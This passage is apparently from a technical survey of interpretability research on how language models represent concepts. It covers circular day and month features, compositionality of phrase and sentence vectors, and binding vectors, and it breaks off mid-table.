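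One objection is that developers train and release one specific set of weights, whose angles are definite. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the angles may be specific to one training run, so a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that they are stable across several runs. Another objection is that their framework only relabels assumptions researchers already make. They reply that it turns the dispute between Park and Golechha into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim that concepts are orthogonal.

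The requirement matters most for claims based on cosines and distances, such as nearest-neighbour scores. It matters less for steering experiments. If adding a particular vector at a particular layer makes a model output "Beijing" instead of "China", the same intervention will have that effect in any other coordinates, provided it is converted correctly.

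## Concepts arranged in circles and curves

No single offset can take each day of the week to the next unless all seven days have the same vector. If adding $o$ took every day to the next, adding it seven times would take Monday back to Monday, so $7o=0$ and therefore $o=0$. Placing the days along a single direction doesn't preserve their cyclic order either. If Monday to Sunday occupy positions 1 to 7 on a line, Sunday is the farthest day from Monday, although the two are adjacent in the week.

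Two dimensions are enough. Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and give day $j$ the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right)$$

Every day is now equally far from the day before and the day after, and rotating any day's point by about 51.4 degrees gives the next day. A single matrix can therefore map each day to the next, like the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues studied. But the relation fails the parallelogram test because the offset between consecutive days varies. The offsets from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday, for example, have a cosine of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

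### Looking for features that need a plane

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such circles. They first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. On their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of these conditions:

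- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, so the two aren't independent, and most points have two non-zero coordinates under any rotation of the axes. Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, which is high for a circle. The second is the largest share of points that lie near zero along a single direction, over all choices of direction and shift, which is low for a circle.

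The circle still lies in a plane, and a linear probe can recover both of its coordinates. The circle contradicts the strong linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires each feature to have a single direction.

Engels and colleagues searched using sparse autoencoders. When an autoencoder has to reconstruct points around a circle from a few active features, it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, and neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity. The researchers therefore grouped the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time, and applied their two scores. In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lie in order around a circle. They picked out these groups by eye, but the groups also ranked near the top on the scores, at 9th, 28th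 and 15th out of 1,000 respectively. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

### What models do with the circle

To test use, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
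| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles, but its answers are no more accurate than guesses, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers edited the hidden state of the starting day. They trained a linear probe to map its top five principal components onto a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt that started on the new day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended on the angle.

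Editing with the autoencoder's circle also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer then scored 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 higher with the trained probe's circle. But the autoencoder's circle transferred better to layer 6. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles there, the difference was 2.32 with the autoencoder's and close to zero with the probe's.

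These edits show that later layers read the starting day from the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B then computes the answer by addition rather than by rotating the point around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The strongest evidence comes from patching. The model combines the month and the interval at the last token in layer 18. Replacing the relevant part of the hidden state there with the same part from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions without patching. Patching in the other direction made the model answer an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct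 sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

Probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle of period 10, for example, tracks the last digit of the sum.

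The circle of months therefore provides an input to the calculation and appears again with the answer, but the model calculates with ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward intervals, so other models may do the calculation by rotating around the circle. Their result still weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the day and month circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks.

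### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to word counts. They start from a table whose entries are close to the pointwise mutual information behind word2vec:

$$M(i,j)=\frac{P(i,j)-P(i)P(j)}{\tfrac12\big(P(i,j)+P(i)P(j)\big)}$$

Earlier work showed that word2vec's vectors approximately consist of the table's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

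If how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, January appears with March as often as June does with August. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then the row above shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. An example with four seasons and invented values is enough to show the consequences.

| M | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
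| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a pattern that the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. One example is (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine wave sampled at four points. When the table is multiplied by this pattern, the winter row gives 1, the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the other two rows give −1 and 0. The result is the same pattern, so the eigenvalue is 1. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) also has eigenvalue 1. The remaining eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2.

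The same happens for a cycle of any length $n$. If $C(d)$ is the entry for two words $d$ steps apart, multiplying the table by a cosine wave with $k$ cycles gives

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+d)}{n}=\left[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n}$$

The sine terms cancel because $C(d)=C(-d)$. The bracket is the eigenvalue, and the sine wave with the same $k$ shares it.

The constant pattern disappears when one subtracts the mean. Scaling the other three to length 1 and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' vectors:

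- winter = (0.71, 0, 0.22)
- spring = (0, 0.71, −0.22)
- summer = (−0.71, 0, 0.22)
- autumn = (0, −0.71, −0.22)

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle. The third alternates up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle. Nearby seasons co-occur more than distant ones, so the slowest pair of waves has the largest eigenvalue, and the two leading components therefore show a circle.

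Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in vectors built from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Historical years formed an open curve with kinks around the two world wars, where a large number of articles breaks the symmetry. They had to leave out "May" when fitting the month circle to static embeddings because it is also a verb, but the prompt allowed Gemma to distinguish the two senses. Their proofs cover only word2vec-like models, so the theory doesn't yet explain the match they observed with Gemma.

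### The circle without the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from how months occur together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month entry to the chance level. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

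Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so these words carry enough information to arrange the months. The eigenvalues of a seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the edit changes only 144 entries. A table of just the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a table of the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not. The result also depends on compression, because vectors with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including its missing links between months.

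Korchinski and colleagues explained in the same way why the gender offset withstands a similar edit, but they used yes-or-no attributes instead of a continuous one such as the time of year.

### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to any group of changes that leaves the co-occurrence table the same. For the twelve months, these changes are shifts around the year. In a corpus of 17 million tokens, the interval between two months predicted 87% of the variation in the table. After the best rotation onto the predicted circles, the month vectors had an average cosine of 0.96 with their predicted positions, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

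Their second case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One can transpose all the chords by the same interval, or apply an inversion that swaps major and minor. If neither changes how often chords occur together, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. This symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the table, and the cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

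The evidence is weaker for stars and other celestial objects. If co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two objects are in the sky, their vectors should follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. In a corpus of four astronomy books, the average cosine was only 0.55, but Storan and colleagues found the predicted patterns in the hidden states of five of seven language models.

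### Distance along a curve

A curve that bends through several dimensions can make cosine similarity misleading. Suppose the months' vectors combine three equally strong pairs of waves, with one, two and three cycles a year. The cosine between months separated by an angle $\theta$ is then

$$\tfrac13(\cos\theta+\cos2\theta+\cos3\theta)$$

Adjacent months have a cosine similarity of 0.46, months two apart have −0.33, and months four apart have 0. By this measure, January is closer to May than to March. If distance is instead measured along the curve, by adding up the steps from one month to the next, May is twice as far from January as March is.

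Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which this works. Their main assumption is that cosine similarity tracks the distance between concepts locally, falling as that distance grows. Write the cosine between two nearby concepts at distance $d$ as $g(d^2)$. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is

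$$2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2$$

so every short step along the curve has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the distance between the concepts. They prove that shortest paths along the curve therefore match shortest paths between the concepts, up to this choice of unit. The theorem supports a narrower version of the nearness claim, in which cosine is a guide to meaning among close neighbours but not necessarily between distant items.

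*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, for weekdays and months, distances along the curve in the model's hidden states correlate strongly with distances along a matching curve in its output probabilities.

### Autoencoders that cut curves into pieces

A sparse autoencoder describes hidden states with separate directions, so a curve is an awkward object for it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways it could succeed. In the first, a small fixed set of features $S$ rebuilds every point $x$ on the curve to within a small error:

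$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

A few features could together represent a circle of weekdays, with the same ones active for each day in different proportions. Alternatively, in tiling, each feature responds to one stretch of the circle, such as Tuesday and Wednesday.

They found that autoencoders mix the two in practice. Many redundant features are active at each point, some selective and some not, which they call dilution. On artificial data made from known curves, a compact set of features emerged only when the number of active features was about right. When more were active, the autoencoder spread each curve over redundant features.

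A feature labelled "Wednesday" may be one piece of a circle, so someone who reads a dictionary one feature at a time can miss the circle. Pushing the hidden state along that feature alone also moves it off the curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving between the average hidden states of "Wednesday" and "Thursday" instead produced smooth changes in the output probabilities. Bhalla and colleagues also conclude that grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss curves. They instead group features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Engels and colleagues had been unsure why they found so few interpretable circles, and their grouping method may be one reason.

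### A shared arrangement without a shared direction

A circle relates words within one family, but words in two different families can also correspond, as "boiling water" does to 100 °C. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied how gemma-2-2b-it represents such links. They made difference-of-means steering vectors for 18 water words, including "ice", "slush", "warm water" and "steam", and for every whole degree from −20 to 110 °C. The texts used to make the water vectors contained no numerical temperatures, and those used for the temperature vectors contained no water words.

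They then took offsets from colder to warmer within each family and paired each verbal offset with its numerical counterpart. For example, they paired the offset from "icy water" to "boiling water" with the offset from 1 to 100 °C. If both families shared a "warmer" direction, paired offsets would be roughly parallel. At layer 10, the average cosine between paired offsets was only 0.07.

To test arrangement, Cowley and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to the offsets. They calculated the cosine distances between all 1,176 pairs of the 49 offsets within each family, never comparing vectors across the two families. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.62. Shuffling which word had which temperature gave an average correlation of 0.31, and 95% of shuffles were below 0.41. The shuffled average is well above zero because two offsets that share an endpoint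 tend to be similar however words and temperatures are paired.

A small example shows how both results can hold at once. In four dimensions, let the water words use only the first two coordinates and the temperatures only the last two:

| Water | Vector | Temperature | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 8 °C | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| warm | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| boiling | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

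Every water offset is at right angles to every temperature offset. Within each family, the first step is at right angles to the second and has a cosine of 0.71 with the full offset from cold to boiling. The two families have identical tables of cosines. A single matrix that copies the first two coordinates into the last two would turn each water word into its temperature, so the correspondence is easy to read out even though the families share no direction. An attention head could in principle apply such a map through its query and key matrices.

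The pattern appeared at all nine layers tested, and also in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for three common metaphors, such as arguments as war, although removing weak steering vectors changed the result for ideas as food. Of ten pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, only two matched better than chance.

The two families may share something other than temperature. Any two scales that run smoothly from low to high could have similar tables of offsets when lined up in order. Shuffling the labels destroys that order, so the shuffled comparison can't rule out this explanation. The temperature texts were also templates in which little but the number changed, so their vectors may represent the size of the number more than heat. Repeating the test in Fahrenheit gave the same 0.62 with different numbers, so the result probably doesn't depend on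 particular digits, but it could still depend on the size of the numbers. Comparing the water words with an unrelated scale, such as prices, would help to separate these explanations. The temperature vectors were also weak, with only 40% of the Celsius vectors at layer 10 scoring above 0.5 out of 2 when used for steering.

Cowley and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses the arrangement. They suggest that it lets the model compare distant families with little computation, but they did not look for a component that maps one family to another. A direct test would fit such a map on some of the words, look for attention heads that apply something like it, and disable those heads while the model answers questions such as how hot boiling water is. If the answers got worse while the model could still name temperatures and describe water, that would be evidence that the model relies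 on the shared arrangement.

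## Are phrases and sentences built from the vectors of their parts?

People can understand "magenta watermelon" the first time they read it, because its meaning follows from the meanings of the two words and the way they fit together. Linguists call this property compositionality. Applied to language models, the word has at least three meanings:

1. The vector of a phrase is close to the sum of the vectors of its parts, so $w\approx u+v$. This is additive composition.
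2. The vector of a phrase is close to some simple function of the vectors of its parts, $w\approx f(u,v)$, and the function is the same for every phrase.
3. The model gives correct answers about new combinations. It should accept, for example, that a red car is a red vehicle, but not that a small elephant is a small animal.

Additive composition is a special case of composition by a simple function, and neither guarantees correct answers. A program that adds up GloVe vectors, for example, composes additively but can't answer questions. A transformer can answer correctly without forming a single vector for a phrase, because it keeps a separate hidden state for each token and can use all of them. A researcher who wants to test a phrase vector therefore has to make one first, for example by averaging the hidden states of the phrase's words.

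### What a sum cannot express

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words, so their vectors have the same sum. Adding a position vector to each word, as BERT does, changes nothing if one then adds everything up:

$$(\text{dog}+p_1)+(\text{bites}+p_2)+(\text{man}+p_3)=(\text{man}+p_1)+(\text{bites}+p_2)+(\text{dog}+p_3)$$

The word vectors in "green square, blue circle" and "blue square, green circle" also have equal sums. The sum preserves which colours and shapes are present but loses which colour goes with which shape (keeping track of this is called binding).

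Other simple functions for combining word vectors can preserve word order, which plain addition loses. For example, doubling the first word's vector before adding gives different results for the two sentences about the dog, as does multiplying each word's vector by a matrix that depends on the word's position.

Idioms are a problem for both vector addition and composition functions. Adding the vectors for "hot" and "dog" combines heat with an animal, but "hot dog" means a sausage in a bun. A function that works for "hot soup" and "hot pan" can't be expected to produce that meaning, so a model has to learn the meaning of the whole phrase.

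These limits apply when the model processes each part separately. If it processes the whole sentence at once, attention changes each word's hidden state according to the words around it, and the average of those states can differ between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". But in that case attention has already combined the words before the researcher averages their vectors. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for some models, processing the parts together also matters when adding the vectors of two pieces of a word. In Aya and Gemma 2, the sum resembled the vector of the whole word, up to a linear map, even when the model had processed each piece separately. In the Llama models, the sum resembled it only when the model had processed both pieces together.

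### How close "red" plus "ball" comes to "red ball"

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, 2025) tested embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, along with BERT. Their main dataset has 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They embedded each compound and its two parts separately, then used six functions to predict the compound's vector from the parts' vectors $u$ and $v$. They compared the predicted vector with the real one by cosine similarity.

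| Function | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Addition | $u+v$ |
| Weighted addition | $\alpha u+\beta v$ |
| Multiplication | each coordinate of $u$ times the same coordinate of $v$ |
| Dilation | $(u\cdot u)\,v+(\lambda-1)(u\cdot v)\,u$ |
| Ridge regression | $Au+Bv$, with fitted matrices $A$ and $B$ |
| Multilayer perceptron | the output of a small non-linear network |

As a baseline, they computed the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". They then compared the two sets of cosines using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

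| Embeddings | Cosine: addition | Cosine: ridge regression | Cosine: perceptron | Divergence from baseline: addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

BERT has the highest cosine for addition, 0.891, but by far the lowest divergence. Random compounds are also very similar in its space, so that cosine is unremarkable.

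Nagar and colleagues were surprised that plain addition did nearly as well as any other method. Weighted addition and dilation did no better, but this is limited evidence because dilation also produces a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$. Multiplication failed in every case, with cosines of about zero or below.

When a compound's vector has a cosine of 0.85 with the sum of its parts, the component perpendicular to the sum still accounts for $1-0.85^2$, or about 28%, of the vector's squared length. "Houseboat" and "boathouse" have the same sum, and if each had a cosine of 0.85 with it, their cosine with each other could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1. Addition can therefore score highly for both words even if their vectors are very different.

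The study then turned to simpler phrases, using every combination of 25 adjectives with 25 nouns. The average cosine between the sum and the phrase was 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI. For the 300 phrases with a colour, Nagar and colleagues compared the sum with other expressions. In the Google and Mistral models, the order from nearest to farthest from "red ball" was roughly:

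1. "red-colored ball"
2. the sum of "red" and "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

In OpenAI's model, the sum was no longer clearly nearer than the two short sentences.

The sum almost had to beat the single words. Suppose the phrase has the same cosine $a$ with each word, and the two words have a cosine $c$ with each other. With vectors of length 1, the cosine between the phrase and the sum is

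$$\frac{a+a}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=a\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

This is larger than $a$ whenever $c$ is below 1. For example, it is 0.87 when $a=0.7$ and $c=0.3$. A more interesting result is that the sum was also closer to the phrase than two sentences with the same meaning were. This could count as a success for addition, but it also suggests that the extra words in those sentences affect the vectors without adding meaning. A harder test would be whether "red ball" is closer to "red" plus "ball" than to "maroon ball" or "red balloon".

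The idioms also give reason to doubt that the embeddings reflect the meaning of whole compounds. If they did, the sum of the parts' vectors should fit "bookstore" much better than "hotdog". People had rated how easily each compound's meaning can be predicted from its parts, and these ratings correlated with the fit of the sum at 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral. The correlations are in the expected direction, but the ratings account for only 5% to 8% of the variation in fit. In BERT, the correlation was −0.11.

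Addition worked just as well on 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, the cosine was 0.862 for these and 0.854 for real compounds. Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. The experiment doesn't support that, because every model in it was trained, and training could have taught them to combine familiar pieces. Comparing them with untrained copies would test the claim. The result does show that addition isn't limited to compounds the models have memorised. If anything, an invented compound should be easier to predict, since the model can use only its pieces.

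### Sentences as sums of concepts

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked whether sentence vectors are sums of vectors for the concepts in the sentence. They used 2,458 sentences from a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. A request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location". The sentences use 90 combinations of concepts, with a mean of about 27 sentences per combination. Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination.

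They put the labels in a table $A$, with one row per combination and a 1 for each concept present, and the average vectors in a table $U$. Additive composition means that $AX\approx U$, where each row of $X$ is the vector of one concept. To test this on new combinations, they left out one combination $i$ at a time, fitted the concept vectors to the rest, and predicted the missing average:

$$X=A_{-i}^{+}\,U_{-i},\qquad \hat u_i=a_iX$$

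Here $A_{-i}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares fit, and $a_i$ is the row of labels for the missing combination. This is the parallelogram rule on a larger scale. For example, if every sentence had only two concepts, one could predict "genre, price" by taking "genre, location", subtracting "location, date" and adding "date, price".

Guo and colleagues measured the cosine between the predicted and the real average, and how often the real average was among the five nearest to the prediction. They repeated both measurements 100 times with the rows of labels shuffled.

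| Vectors | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Among the five nearest | Among the five nearest, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, a sentence-embedding model | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, averaged hidden states | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |
| BERT before training | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% | 4% |
| BERT after 2 million training steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% | 4% |

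The first three rows show that the average vector for a new combination is fairly predictable from its concepts. They don't show that the vectors of individual sentences are sums, because averaging removes much of what is specific to each sentence. The prediction also missed the five nearest in more than 40% of cases.

For SBERT, the study repeated the test at every layer:

| Layer | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Among the five nearest |
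|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.889 | 0.781 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 62% |
| 6 (output) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |

Guo and colleagues describe a rise through the layers, a peak at layer 4 or 5 and an abrupt fall at the last layer that they attribute to specialisation for the model's task. The cosine falls a lot at the last layer, but the shuffled cosine falls even further, so the gap between them is widest there. Much of the fall therefore reflects a general drop in similarity between vectors. When they divide the gap by the largest gap possible at each layer, the score falls less sharply, from 0.66 to 0.56. The changes in retrieval are also small, since the difference between 59% and 66% is about six of the 90 combinations.

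### How much of the score is word overlap?

SBERT's input layer already found 59% of the combinations, as many as its output layer. Attention has not added any context at the input layer, so a sentence's vector there is little more than an average of static embeddings. Sentences about cinemas probably share words such as "movie" and "playing", and a bag of such words would be enough to pass the test. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it breaks the link between labels and words along with any link between labels and meaning.

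Results from BERT before training support the same conclusion. With random weights, its retrieval score was 44% of the combinations, the same as after a million training steps. The untrained model's vectors were all so similar that the cosine could hardly distinguish real labels from shuffled ones, although the retrieval test could. Guo and colleagues relied on the cosines when they concluded that additive generalisation emerges during training. The words remain identifiable in the untrained model, as in the random networks that Heap and colleagues tested, and that seems to account for most of the retrieval score.

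Researchers had worked out controls for this problem several years earlier. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Yu and Ettinger correlated these ratings with the cosine between the two phrase vectors at each layer. The correlations were strong, especially when the phrase vector was an average over tokens.

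They then kept only the 410 pairs in which the two phrases contain the same words in opposite order. People gave "adult female" and "female adult" a similarity of 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.382. Summing separate word vectors gives every pair a cosine of exactly 1, so it can't predict which pairs people find more similar. The transformers' correlations fell sharply and were often about zero. Averaged vectors lost their advantage, which suggests that their earlier success came from representing the individual words.

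Placing the phrases in full sentences helped somewhat. XLM-RoBERTa's averaged phrase vectors went from no correlation to the highest of any model. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a special token that stands for the whole input kept a comparatively strong correlation in the later layers even without a sentence around the phrase. These models therefore showed some evidence of composition, but it was much weaker than it had appeared from the original scores.

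Cosine may have hidden some of it, because rogue dimensions distort cosine in several of these models. Yu and Ettinger also ran a test that doesn't depend on cosine, in which they trained a small non-linear classifier to recognise paraphrases. Its controlled version used 11,770 pairs of phrases that share exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" and "telecommunications infrastructure" are paraphrases, while "communication infrastructure" and "data infrastructure" are not. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), which repeated their procedures, reports that performance dropped significantly on the controlled versions of both tests.

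These five models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the control is just as necessary for newer embeddings, because the random pairs that Nagar and colleagues used as a baseline mostly have no words in common, while a compound always shares its parts with the sum.

### Decodable combinations and wrong answers

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer with what one can read from their hidden states. They tested a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a larger model from each of four families: LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. There were three tasks:

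- AddOne asks whether adding or removing an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, they may not have arrested a thief.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as in the examples of the red car and the small elephant.
- CompComb asks whether a compound names a kind of the thing it mentions. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't.

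The models' answers were erratic. Instruction tuning lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score on AddOne from 78.0 to 18.0 out of 100, and Gemma 2's score on CompComb fell from 77.0 with 2 billion parameters to 45.2 with 9 billion. But linear probes trained on the hidden states for AddOne and PLANE, and a comparison of cosines for CompComb, stayed above a random baseline in all the models and usually did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but often fail to use it in their answers.

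Some of the scores suggest a simpler reason for the wrong answers, which is that some models favor one answer regardless of the question. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers are "yes". Three models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, which fits always giving the more common answer if it is correct for about 85% of the questions. Random guessing would then score about 57, so a score of 18 suggests a strong bias toward the wrong answer. A probe trained on the task's labels should have less of this problem, since training corrects such biases.

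The study still illustrates why the three meanings of compositionality need separate tests, because the probes alone suggest that these models are compositional and the prompts alone suggest that they are not. Dhar and colleagues note that their probes don't show whether the models use the information.

### Binding a property to its owner

A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short texts. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, so a model asked which city Bob lives in should answer "Bangkok".

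They proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with matching vectors, called binding vectors, and adds these to the hidden states of the name and the country. For the pair in place $k$,

$$\text{name state}=f(\text{name})+b_k,\qquad \text{country state}=g(\text{country})+c_k$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model would select the country whose binding vector matches Bob's. This method uses addition only within each token's hidden state. Adding all four hidden states together would again give the same total however the names and countries were paired.

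The main experiment used LLaMA-30B and swapped the binding vectors:

1. Run the model on many texts with different names and countries, and average the difference between the hidden states of the second and the first country. The countries themselves should average out, leaving $\Delta_c=c_2-c_1$. The same calculation for the names gives $\Delta_b=b_2-b_1$.
2. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob, and save its hidden states.
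3. Add $\Delta_c$ to the state of "France" and subtract it from the state of "Thailand". If the proposal is right, "France" now has $c_2$, which matches Bob, and "Thailand" has $c_1$, which matches Alice.
4. Ask where each person lives, and count an answer as correct if it follows the original text.

An accuracy near 0 means that the model assigned each person the other one's city.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
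|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length instead | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The double swap is the most convincing result. If the edits had merely damaged the hidden states, a second edit should have done more damage, but it restored the original answers. Erasing the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors reduced accuracy to chance, and adding suitable vectors restored it. Together, these results are good evidence that the model relies on binding vectors in these texts.

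Binding vectors from one task can also work in another. In a task with three pairs of names and countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original binding vectors with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the original vectors, 0.80 with vectors from a task about fruits and 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, about the same as guessing. Mixtures of binding vectors usually worked too, but the model confused two pairs when their vectors were too close together.

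The same mechanism appeared in all sufficiently large models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps became more effective as the models got larger. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task that the model solves in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal. Their texts were very short, with only two or three pairs.

### Longer lists need more than position

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups. They used nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two binding tasks, and two of them did the full set of ten. Earlier work had suggested that models find an answer by its place in the list, for example by looking up whatever belongs to the second person. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional mechanism with two others:

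- A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. To find what Ann loves, the model looks for the item bound to "Ann".
- A reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer itself.

A model sometimes needs a direct pointer to find an answer because the lexical mechanism can't work. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state of "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", because a decoder-only model can't use later words when it processes earlier ones. So to answer who loves tea, the model can't search for a name marked with "tea". It has to first establish that "Tim" is the answer and then point to that word.

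To separate the three, they ran a model on pairs of texts like these:

| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
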